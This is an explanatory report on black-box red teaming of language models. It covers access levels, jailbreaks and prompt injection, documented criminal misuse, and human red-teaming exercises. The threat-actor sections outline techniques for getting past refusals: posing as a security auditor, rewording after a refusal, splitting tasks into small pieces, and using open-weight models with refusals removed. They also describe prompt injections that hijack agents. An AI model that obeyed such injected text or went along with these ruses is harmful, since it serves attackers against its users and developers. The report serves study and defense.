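# Black-Box Red Teaming of Language Models: Simulating Attackers Without Insider Knowledge

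## What is black-box red teaming of a language model?

Black-box red teaming tests a language model by attacking it without access to its internal workings. Testers send requests, read the replies, and try to make the model do something its developer has tried to prevent. AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers use the method, partly because it needs no more access than a paying customer has.

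A language model is a program that takes in text and returns text by repeatedly predicting which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. According to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2025), developers train a model first on a very large body of text, then on example tasks and answers, and then on people's judgments of its replies. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it learns. In the later stages, developers also teach the model to refuse certain requests. Even so, as Verma and colleagues point out, nobody can predict exactly what the model will be able to do or write, which is a large part of the reason for testing it with attacks.

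Most people use a language model only through a product. The product adds hidden instructions from the developer (the system prompt), which the model receives before the user's first message. It also adds filters on inputs and outputs, rules about who may hold an account, and often tools such as web search. Any of these that serves to stop harmful use is a safeguard, and so is the model's own training to refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes such safeguards for one model: trained refusals, classifiers (automatic systems that sort requests into allowed and suspect), and offline detection of misuse. The model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI judges to be higher-risk, so two testers who send the same words from different accounts may get different answers.

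Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced two products built on one underlying model, shows how much the safeguards around a model matter. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. When they detect one, a weaker model answers and the user gets a notice. Mythos 5, which is for a small group of approved users, lacks some of those safeguards. An attack that fails on Fable 5 might well succeed on Mythos 5, so a test result for one product may not apply to another built on the same model.

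Some safeguards are invisible from outside. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that at launch Anthropic planned to subtly degrade the model's answers to prompts that seemed aimed at building rival frontier models. Developers who used the model got no signal when this happened. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Anthropic switched to a visible fallback on June 11, two days after the launch. Before that, an outside tester who received a poor answer could not tell whether the model was bad at the task or a safeguard had degraded the answer. Insider knowledge is anything about a system that an ordinary user cannot see, including the design of its safeguards, its weights, its training data and its hidden instructions.

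### Where red teaming comes from

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system, with its owner's consent or for the public good, to find its failures before others exploit them. Verma and colleagues trace the practice to US military simulations of the 1960s, in which a red team represented the Soviet Union. Computer security developed a similar practice at about the same time. Once many users could share one machine over communication lines, the US government began sponsoring "tiger teams" to break in. In the early studies, these teams got into virtually every system they tried. In June 1997, the National Security Agency played the red team in Eligible Receiver 97, a no-notice Defense Department exercise with mock cyberattacks. The routine commercial form of this practice is the penetration test, an authorized attack on a live computer system.

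The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a *red team* as a group with authority to "emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities". The team therefore has to decide which adversary to emulate. Security engineers call a description of that adversary a threat model. It states what the assumed attacker wants, knows and can do, and what resources they have. For language models, those resources include the query budget, which is the number of inputs the attacker may send to the target. A bored student with one free account and a criminal group with hundreds of accounts and a month to spare require different threat models, because a product that withstands the student may still fail against the group.

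Red teaming also differs from running a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Verma and colleagues liken benchmarks to the tests that programmers rerun whenever they change their code, and red teaming to finding new bugs and writing new tests for them. Much of the difference is that red teamers can use adaptive attacks, which they revise in response to the target's defenses. People can do this by hand, and since 2022 researchers have also used other language models to do it.

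### Four kinds of access

The terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" come from software testing. In NIST's entry for *black box testing*, the tester has no knowledge of the internal structure of the thing under test. Its entry for *focused testing*, which covers what most people call grey-box testing, allows some knowledge, and its entry for *White Box Testing* requires "explicit and substantial knowledge". These definitions are based on what the tester knows. For a language model, what the tester can do with the system matters at least as much, because a description of a network with billions of weights is a poor substitute for being able to run calculations on them.

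*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines levels of access to a model. A tester with black-box access can design inputs, send them to the model and analyze the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words or some of its activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing an input). White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights, activations and gradients (which measure how a small change in one number would alter the output), and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further).

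Outside-the-box access is access to information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as documentation, code, training data, and internal test results. It can accompany any of the other three kinds of access, and it ranges from a short public summary to full records of training.

The table follows Casper and colleagues' list of the techniques each level allows. The outside-the-box column shows which techniques that information allows on its own, without query access to the model.

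| Technique | What the tester does | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets | Runs a prepared list of inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manual attacks | Writes attacks by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transfer attacks | Develops an attack on one model and uses it on another | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gradient-free attacks | Searches automatically, guided by the replies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
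| Probability-guided attacks | Searches, guided by word probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gradient-based attacks | Calculates which changes to the input will help | No | No | Yes | No |
| Hybrid attacks | Combines gradients with other kinds of search | No | No | Yes | No |
| Latent space attacks | Alters the model's activations directly | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Studies the internal mechanisms behind a behavior | No | No | Yes | No |
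| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further to bring out dormant abilities | No | No | Yes | No |
| Methodological evaluation | Reviews how the developer built the system | No | No | No | Yes |
| Data evaluation | Inspects the training data | No | No | No | Yes |
| Complementary evaluation | Aims new tests at what internal tests left out | No | No | No | Yes |
| Use of source code | Reads the code | No | No | No | Yes |
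| Copying the weights | Takes the model away | No | No | Yes | No |

The grey-box column uses word probabilities as its example, but other kinds of grey-box access would allow different things. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which a tester can run any process on the model through an intermediary but cannot copy the weights. This allows every white-box technique in the table except the last, so it is attractive to a developer who fears theft of the weights.

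A black-box tester can use four of the 15 techniques, all of which consist of sending inputs and reading the outputs. Casper and colleagues think this is not enough for a rigorous audit. But how much access a tester should have depends partly on how much attackers have. A developer who supplies word probabilities along with the text gives every customer grey-box access. If anyone can download the weights, every attacker has white-box access, and a black-box test simulates only the attackers who do not use it.

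### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer has tried to make it refuse. A jailbreak can be instructive even if the help isn't dangerous. In an exercise from *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for training models to put a developer's instructions above a user's, the system message gives the model a secret four-digit PIN and orders it never to reveal it. A user who gets the PIN has carried out a small jailbreak that harms no one and that anyone can check. Models are still bad at keeping such secrets, as *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) reports.

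Red teaming can also look for cases where a model wrongly refuses a harmless request. In one version of the PIN exercise, the attacker takes an innocent request for a made-up four-digit number to use in testing and rewords it to sound forbidden. The attack works if a cautious model refuses. This failure matters commercially because honest users leave a product that turns them away.

Prompt injection is text planted in material a model reads that makes it follow the planter's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. Suppose someone asks a model to translate a web page into Spanish, and a sentence on the page tells the model to print a certain phrase instead. If the model prints the phrase, the injection has worked, and the victim is the user. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes an early worldwide competition that included a similar challenge. Competitors added text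 to the end of a developer's translation prompt and tried to make the model print a fixed boast.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as the software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained. Willison, who coined "prompt injection", reserves it for attacks on applications that combine a developer's trusted text with untrusted text from elsewhere, and defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety measures built into the model itself (definitions reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). By these definitions, the PIN exercise looks rather like an injection, because the user's message and the developer's secret instructions reach the model together. It is often easier to tell the two apart by who the attacker is. Someone who attacks through their own messages to the model is jailbreaking it, while someone who leaves text for it to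 find in another person's documents is injecting.

Developers worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Anthropic describes it as anything that lets a user use a model "as if its safeguards were not present". Other jailbreaks work only in narrow circumstances or need new effort for each request.

Even in a simple game, testers have to define what counts as a successful attack. *Tensor Trust* (2023) drew on an online game in which players tried to extract an access code from a model, and its benchmark counted an extraction only when the reply repeated the code exactly. A model that gave away enough hints to reconstruct the code was still counted as secure. The usual summary figure, the attack success rate, also needs a definition, because it can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals achieved. If a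 tester makes 100 attempts at each of ten forbidden goals and succeeds once per goal, the success rate is 1% of attempts but 100% of goals.

### Realism and the worst case

One reason people give for relying on black-box red teaming is that it resembles what real attackers can do. NIST gave the classic argument in its 2008 guide to testing computer networks. It advised that if the same people are to test from both outside and inside, they should do the outside test first, because inside information that an adversary would lack "would reduce the validity of the test".

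The other claim is that the results indicate how safe a system is. When Anthropic announced Fable 5, it reported that an external bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, and it presented this as evidence that the safeguards were robust. It conceded that ruling out such jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test. Google went further in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI law. It argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

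The first claim can be true of a test while the second is false. What a safety claim needs is some grip on worst-case risk, the most harm that any attacker within a stated class could cause with the system. Let *A* be all the attacks open to that class of attacker, *T* the attacks the testers tried, and *h*(*a*) the harm that attack *a* would do. The test gives the largest *h* found in *T*. Worst-case risk is the largest *h* anywhere in *A*. If the test is realistic, in the sense that everything in *T* is also in *A*, then

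largest *h* in *T* ≤ largest *h* in *A*.

Realism guarantees the inequality but doesn't limit the gap between its two sides. Testers can behave just as real attackers do for 40 hours and miss what a real attacker finds in the forty-first. A test can also find attacks outside *A*. Someone with the weights may discover an attack that no outsider could have found. The result then overstates the danger from outsiders, though the attack would matter a great deal if the weights leaked.

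According to the same NIST guide that argues for realism, testers have limited time and tend to avoid techniques that might damage the system, while malicious attackers take as long as they like and use whatever works. The guide also describes a limitation of covert tests, which an organization's management approves without telling the technical staff. These tests give a better indication of everyday security than announced tests do, because nobody is on special alert, but they miss many vulnerabilities because the testers normally get in through the most rudimentary ones.

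Cryptographers have long made the pessimistic assumption that an attacker knows how the system works. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, the second of which was that a cipher should not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. Only the key, which is short and easy to change, has to stay secret. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". NIST's advice on outside testing is to keep the design from the testers so that they resemble an outside attacker, whereas Kerckhoffs's principle suggests giving it to them, because an enemy will eventually get hold of it.

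A language-model product is harder than a cipher to divide into a public design and a small secret key. The developer can rewrite the hidden instructions in an afternoon, but retraining the model or its classifiers after a leak is slow and expensive. If a safeguard works only because outsiders don't know how it works, black-box tests may keep giving good results until someone publishes the details, which will make the product easier to attack even though nothing in it has changed.

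## What do real attackers know, and how do they work?

NIST advises testing from the outside first, which assumes that real adversaries lack inside information. Evidence about people who attack AI systems comes from spam filters, phishing detectors, chatbot conversation logs and, since 2025, documented crimes.

### Attackers who guess

In July 2022, academics and practitioners met in Dagstuhl, Germany, for a seminar on the security of machine learning. Researchers had by then published thousands of papers on the weaknesses of machine-learning models, many of which used gradient-based attacks. Attendees from industry repeatedly said about this work that real attackers guess. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice use simple tactics, and that practitioners have therefore not prioritized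 defenses against the academic attacks.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no incident in which anyone had used gradients. They also got data from a security company that uses a deep-learning system to detect phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, human experts had to review about 9,000 phishing pages that the detector could not classify with confidence. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found decades-old evasion tricks that still work.

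At Facebook, spam had to get past four layers of defenses. The early layers stopped large-scale attacks, including those that depend on sending many queries, and few events reached the deep-learning models at the bottom. The verdict drew on several layers and came after a delay, so a spammer might not know what had triggered it, or even that machine learning was involved. Such a spammer has less than black-box access. Someone attacking a chatbot is better off, because the reply usually shows at once whether the attack worked.

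In a 2021 competition, contestants had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, because an attack that needs few queries may still take a lot of time.

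Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning, and only three of those gave a cost in dollars. The papers also disagreed about what "black-box" means. In one, the attacker knew nothing about the target model and had no similar data to practice on, while in another the attacker had ready-made local models for the same task.

The claim that real attackers don't compute gradients rests mostly on the lack of known cases, and Apruzzese and colleagues admit that "we cannot prove it (yet)". A phishing page optimized with gradients shows no sign of it, and incident reports seldom cover how an attacker prepared. Later papers have repeated the observation more than they have tested it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, still cites Apruzzese and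 colleagues for the lack of any known case.

Gradients may also matter less than the argument implies. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a gradient-based attack and responds to the objection that real attackers would not use one. It argues that an attacker without gradients could run much the same search by making random changes and keeping the best result. If so, a patient outsider might eventually find some of the weaknesses that a researcher with white-box access finds quickly.

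One argument for concentrating on simple attacks is economic. *SpacePhish* (2022), another paper on phishing detectors, describes real attackers as weighing costs against benefits, and worst-case scenarios as the exception. This reasoning works well for planning spam defenses, because a company can tolerate some spam getting through. It is much less useful where a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

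### Jailbreaks in chat logs

Anyone can attack a language model by typing to it, whereas spammers and phishers have to disguise their messages and pages. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) tried to measure how sophisticated attacks on language models are. They pooled 2,224,629 conversations from six public datasets. Nearly two million came from LMSYS and WildChat, which are collections of general chatbot use. The rest came from ShareGPT, a site that encouraged people to share their "wildest ChatGPT conversations", the OASST2 dataset, and red-teaming events at the hacker convention DEF CON in two successive years.

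The researchers defined a jailbreak by its outcome because two million conversations were too many to read and judge for each user's intent. Automatic classifiers scored messages for toxicity. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's side scored above 0.5, as an unsuccessful one if only the user's side did, and as normal otherwise. By this definition, there were 36,288 successful and 73,941 unsuccessful jailbreaks, together about 5% of the total.

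From these they sampled 103,981 conversations, spread as evenly as possible over the datasets and the three types. They measured the complexity of the users' messages in a dozen ways, including how predictable a message was to a small language model, how varied its vocabulary was, how much a compression algorithm could shrink it, how hard it was to read, and how well each turn followed from the one before.

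To compare two types of conversation, they used a statistic called Cliff's delta. If *X* is a random value from one group and *Y* a random value from the other, then

δ = P(*X* > *Y*) − P(*X* < *Y*).

The effect size runs from −1 to 1, and the researchers treated anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible. The average over 36 comparisons was 0.016. Only three fell outside the negligible range, all between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. The largest was 0.20, for length, which means that if you repeatedly draw one message from each group, the same group will supply the longer one about 60% of the time. The two DEF CON events differed more from each other, although both drew on the same community.

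Only the WildChat dataset allowed comparisons over a long period. Its users' messages hardly changed in toxicity or complexity, but the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, which the researchers attribute to OpenAI's updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They conclude that jailbreakers are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity and that there is no endless arms race. In their view, the main threat to this balance is academics publishing cleverer attacks for others to copy.

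The data support a narrower conclusion, largely because toxicity is a poor sign of a jailbreak. By this definition, a user who swears at a chatbot and gets sworn at in return has jailbroken it, while one who politely poses as a security consultant and gets working malware probably counts as normal. The comparison is therefore more between offensive and inoffensive conversations than between attacks and ordinary use.

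Complex wording also doesn't show how much ingenuity went into a request. A user may arrive at a short, plain request on the hundredth try, or copy a long, strange one from a forum without understanding it. If an attacker splits a task into harmless-looking pieces and sends each in a separate conversation, no measure of a single conversation will detect it. Criminals also have little reason to use services that publish their users' chats. Creo and colleagues acknowledge that their logs reflect only what users tried during the period, and that more advanced actors might exceed the ceiling.

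### Crimes with jailbroken models

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to find weaknesses in target organizations' systems, write code to exploit them, and collect passwords and private data. According to Anthropic, AI did 80–90% of the work. Despite its resources, the group got around the model's refusals with methods that any customer could have used. According to Ian Webster, co-founder of the testing company Promptfoo, the attackers convinced the model that it worked for a legitimate security firm doing defensive tests, and they broke the operation into small tasks that looked less harmful individually.

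A criminal who calls himself Trim has described his methods at more length. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), written for the security company Cato Networks, follows his posts on a Russian-language crime forum. The first was a tutorial with six named techniques for getting past the refusals of Claude Opus. (Maor dates it to March 13, 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* dates it to March 31.) One technique was to begin with innocent professional questions so that the model would take the user for an auditor. Another was to start again with a milder version of the request after a refusal. Trim claimed that this worked in 90% of cases, but he was a newcomer trying to impress the forum, and nobody has published a check of the figure.

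The tutorial also covered what to do when Claude kept refusing, which was to use a different model. Trim listed several, and for the hardest cases suggested renting a large server for $3 an hour to run a version of the open-weight model GLM-5 with its refusals removed. For those who wanted to stay with Claude, he named a reseller who sold black-market API keys for $4. (An API key is a code that lets a program use a model at the expense of the key's owner.)

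By June 21, Trim was promoting "AI Pentest Checker," an automated penetration testing tool that he offered to criminals. It combined Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5 with 14 conventional scanning tools, and Trim said it could assess a website and produce a report in under ten minutes. He also said he had adapted its instructions for Opus from a leaked system prompt for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched less than two weeks earlier.

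Maor's view that the leak is very serious seems overstated. It rests on the system prompt being the main source of Fable 5's absolute prohibitions, but Fable 5 also has classifiers that work separately from the prompt, and the leaked text would not show an attacker what they block. Trim's tool ran on another model in any case. Still, the leak gave an outsider some of the developer's own work to build on, which a strictly black-box tester would not have.

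Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations by spies, criminals, propagandists and political activists that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its investigators can see what these people type. In one case, a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, apparently so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The same person had Claude draw up a scheme for scoring journalists. When Claude pointed out the scheme's political bias, the propagandist relabeled the criteria in neutral terms and kept them. These adaptive attacks required no knowledge of how the model works.

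Attackers put more effort into getting accounts. A French-speaking activist wrote a program that searched public software packages for API keys that their owners had exposed by mistake. The activist ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys, rotating them to blend in with the owners' traffic, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used a single key from one victim for about three weeks. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a lone fraudster who used a jailbroken version of Google's Gemini for several jobs, including rotating stolen API keys.

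Stolen keys make some safeguards less effective. If a developer bans an account, the attacker moves to the next key. A developer that gives trusted accounts more latitude, as OpenAI does for cybersecurity, may also give it to whoever stole a trusted customer's key. A red team that works from one registered account would miss both problems, even if it wrote the same prompts as a criminal.

The black market for model access is unreliable for its customers. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap "Claude" access, passed the traffic to a different model, and stole the credentials of people who signed up. Anyone who used that service to develop a jailbreak for Claude would have been testing it on the wrong model.

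One Russian-speaking criminal group planted a prompt injection in an AI vendor's automated testing environment, which made the system reveal the vendor's API keys for several providers. The group then used similar techniques to attack about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was to get access to an unreleased Claude model from Anthropic. It tried more than a dozen routes and all of them failed, but the attempts show that some outside attackers try to gain inside access.

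In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes NCSC officials, who found attackers combining red-teaming software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The attacks were fast, persistent and inexpensive. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack.

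At a conference that month, Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said that many attackers were using older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. At worst, Loui said, they can "just start a new session and try, try again". In one attack, on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in. The agent found and exploited a weakness in 90 minutes, without instructions on how to look for one.

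The cases so far support what the practitioners said in 2022. Attackers reword requests, start over, switch models and buy access, and none of the reports describes anyone computing gradients against a language model. But the reports overrepresent attackers who use monitored services and get caught. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more capable attackers may choose other models to avoid being watched. Anthropic also selected its cases because they were notable or new, and does not present them as typical.

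Some misuse needs no jailbreak. In 2025, Anthropic found North Korean operatives using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies under false identities. Much of what a person needs to get and do such a job is ordinary help with applications and office work. A test that counts only the times an attacker gets past a refusal would miss this misuse, because the requests may have given no grounds for refusal.

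### Six kinds of attacker

For cyberattacks in general, an earlier NCSC assessment put highly capable states in one class, less capable states and organized crime groups in another, and less-skilled hackers for hire in a third. A classification of people who attack language models must also consider access, because an employee with modest skills may be able to do things that a foreign intelligence service cannot. The table covers a closed product, one whose developer does not release the weights.

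| Attacker | Usually knows | Can spend | Does black-box access describe them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | What the product does, and jailbreaks that others have posted | Minutes, on one account | Yes |
| Skilled hobbyist | Published research and leaked system prompts | Many evenings, on a few accounts | Yes, though they know more than the product shows them |
| Organized criminal | The same, plus advice from forums and a trade such as fraud or intrusion | Months, with stolen keys and rented servers | Mostly, but with far more accounts than a normal customer |
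| State | All of this, and whatever its spies can get | Years, with staff and computers of its own | Only until it gets inside |
| Insider | Some of the hidden instructions, safeguards, training data or test results | Little money, but legitimate access | No |
| Thief of weights | The model itself, though perhaps not the filters around it | Enough computing power to run it | No |

These types overlap. The French-speaking activist worked alone and attacked more than 40 organizations. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage operation described in Anthropic's report were undergraduates. Anthropic's investigators no longer treat sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because one person with a capable model can now do what used to take a team.

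State attackers are the hardest to classify by how much they know. The documented state campaigns used black-box methods, but that may be because those methods were good enough, or because these were the only campaigns a company could see. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports that the NCSC expects only highly capable states to have the resources to build their own AI models for attacks, and most other groups to use existing models. A state with its own model does not need to jailbreak someone else's. A state can also gain inside knowledge by getting its people hired. If North Korea can place people in jobs at large technology companies, an AI developer has to consider that one might apply there.

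Insiders vary widely in what they know and what they can access. An employee who writes the policy on forbidden requests may have no special access to the model but know exactly where the policy is vague. An engineer who maintains the classifiers knows what they miss. Contractors and outside evaluators may have unreleased models or accounts with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic reports that criminals have tried to gain access through AI vendors, evaluators and programs for trusted users. Many insiders have an ordinary customer's access to the model plus outside-the-box information, and a few also have white-box access.

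None of these threat reports describes the theft of a leading closed model's weights, so this attacker remains hypothetical in the public record. A thief could run the model on their own computers without the developer's filters or the risk of an account ban. Only the refusals trained into the model would remain, and the thief could try to remove those with further training. A black-box test of the original product would therefore mostly have measured defenses this attacker would not face.

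Even a casual user has white-box access to an open-weight model, but probably doesn't know how to use it. This access matters more as open-weight models improve. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that they are approaching the cyber capabilities of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation that found the open-weight Kimi 2.5 competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks with closed models released only a month or two earlier, though weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

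Few attackers need the skills that white-box access normally demands. Whoever made the version of GLM-5 that Trim recommended presumably altered its weights, but Trim's readers only had to rent a server and run it. The claim that real attackers don't compute gradients could be true of all these readers, and they would still benefit from someone else's white-box work. An attacker can also have white-box access to one model and black-box access to another, as Trim's readers would if they used GLM-5 alongside Claude. They could then practice on the open model, since attacks developed there sometimes transfer to a closed one.

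Outsiders also learn about closed products. Developers describe their safeguards in general terms in papers and announcements, customers extract and post system prompts, and researchers explain how past attacks worked. Webster's account of the Claude Code campaign includes a reproduction of the attack and instructions for setting up the same test on other agents. Criminals can read the same material that defenders need.

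An outside tester who deliberately ignores the published research, the leaked prompts and the advice on criminal forums is simulating someone less informed than Trim. To match a real outsider, testers would need all three, and they would need to keep up with new material, since in Trim's case the leaked prompt was part of a product within two weeks of the model's launch.

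## How do human testers stand in for attackers?

To simulate an attacker such as Trim, an organizer has to choose whom to imitate, recruit testers, tell them what to do, and judge their results. At each step, the testers can end up differing from the attacker in motive, skill, patience or fear of being banned.

In the oldest of the five exercises compared here, from 2022, Anthropic hired crowdworkers (people who do small jobs online) to provoke its early chatbots. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues described the work in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) and published the attacks. The next two exercises tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs using a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported a private bug bounty on a prototype in their paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic's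 blog post about the same research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), also gives the results of a week-long public demo in February 2025.

The last two were public contests against agents, which are models that use tools to act on a user's behalf. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran both contests with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The results are in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

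| Exercise | Testers | Task | Money | Attacks | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, 2022 | 324 | Get a chatbot to say harmful things | Mostly $7.50–$9.50 per five conversations | 38,961 conversations | About 35%, by the testers' own ratings |
| Private bug bounty, reported January 2025 | 183 active | Get ten forbidden questions answered | Up to $15,000 per report | 113 reports | No report answered all ten |
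| Public demo, February 2025 | 339 | Get eight forbidden questions answered | $55,000 paid to four winners | Over 300,000 chats | Four people answered all eight, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Agent contest, March–April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | Make agents break their rules in 44 scenarios | $171,800 in prizes | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 |
| Prompt injection contest, late 2025 | 464 | Hijack agents in 41 scenarios without the user noticing | $40,000 in prizes | 271,588 | 8,648 |

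### Choosing the attacker

Many exercises have had no clear threat model. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six exercises and 104 research papers. In some papers the attacker could only type prompts, while in others the attacker could tamper with the training data. Most of the six exercises had broad targets, such as any "harmful" behavior. Feffer and colleagues called the practice ill-structured and thought that treating it as an answer to every safety worry came close to "security theater". Their list of questions for organizers includes whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's.

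In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues instructed crowdworkers to make the AI "behave badly" and deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Among real attackers, these testers were closest to a casual user with a few minutes to spare.

Sharma and colleagues considered a more specific attacker, a person without scientific training who wants help making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This person can't check the answers, so they need a jailbreak that works reliably, produces detailed answers, and keeps working through the many steps of a technical process. The bounty was therefore for a single method that would get all ten questions answered, rather than for a flaw that produced one excellent answer.

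In the prompt injection contest, the imaginary attacker controlled part of one item the agent would read, such as an email, a file or a web page. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. Testers saw the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to provoke, whereas a real attacker would usually have to find out or guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn.

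That seems too strong. The testers had more information than most attackers, but the rates are averages that include every beginner's failed attempts. A skilled attacker with the same information could do much better. The organizers also switched off most of the models' step-by-step reasoning to make the comparison fair, so the targets differed from what many customers use.

Testers also choose how much of the product to attack. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's testers describe their job as emulating real attacks on complete systems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticizes most of the field for still concentrating on flaws in models, despite decades of broader practice in computer security. Anthropic's private bounty supports the broader approach, because it exposed a mistake in how Anthropic had set up the system that a criminal could have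 used as readily as a clever prompt. One report looked at first like a universal jailbreak, but the tester had benefited from the system sending up to 128 more tokens (words or fragments of words) after the output classifier had flagged a reply.

### Recruiting the testers

Of the 324 crowdworkers, 307 came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the rest from the freelance site Upwork. About 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Nobody tried to get the models to write malicious code, although the models' training data included some programming. In informal experiments, Anthropic's staff found that one type of model would produce offensive material if they asked it to play a malevolent character. None of the crowdworkers' attacks used a similar approach. Some workers asked for instructions for making weapons or drugs, but the researchers could not tell whether these workers knew enough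 to judge the answers.

For the private bounty, Anthropic recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people based on their available time, experience and "demonstrated ethical judgment". They included university professors, experienced contractors and newcomers. Screening for ethics is sensible when the subject is weapons, but it excludes the people the exercise is meant to imitate. It is hard to say how much this matters, because a well-meaning tester can think up the same tricks as a malicious one. Sharma and colleagues concede that their testers represented only some of the potential adversaries.

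An open contest can find talented people whom a selection panel would not think to look for. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. But the results may depend on a handful of people. Dziemian and colleagues looked for attacks that worked on several models and in several scenarios with only small changes of wording, and found five families of them. Four of the five families each came from a single person. The most successful family, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If its inventor had not taken part, the contest might well have missed it.

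Gray Swan is finding such people harder to keep. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The company's online community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking without a lot of effort to keep people interested.

### Pay, time and rules

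Testers paid for attacks tend to produce whatever attacks pay best. On Mechanical Turk, where workers were paid per set of conversations, some wrote a template asking for an insulting word that began with a certain letter and targeted a certain group, then repeatedly swapped in new letters and groups. Short sessions made this worse, according to a 2024 study by Feffer and colleagues, which covered the same exercise and a public event at DEF CON. Testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and typically concentrated on harms that were easy to produce, so risks that take longer to explore may have gone completely untested.

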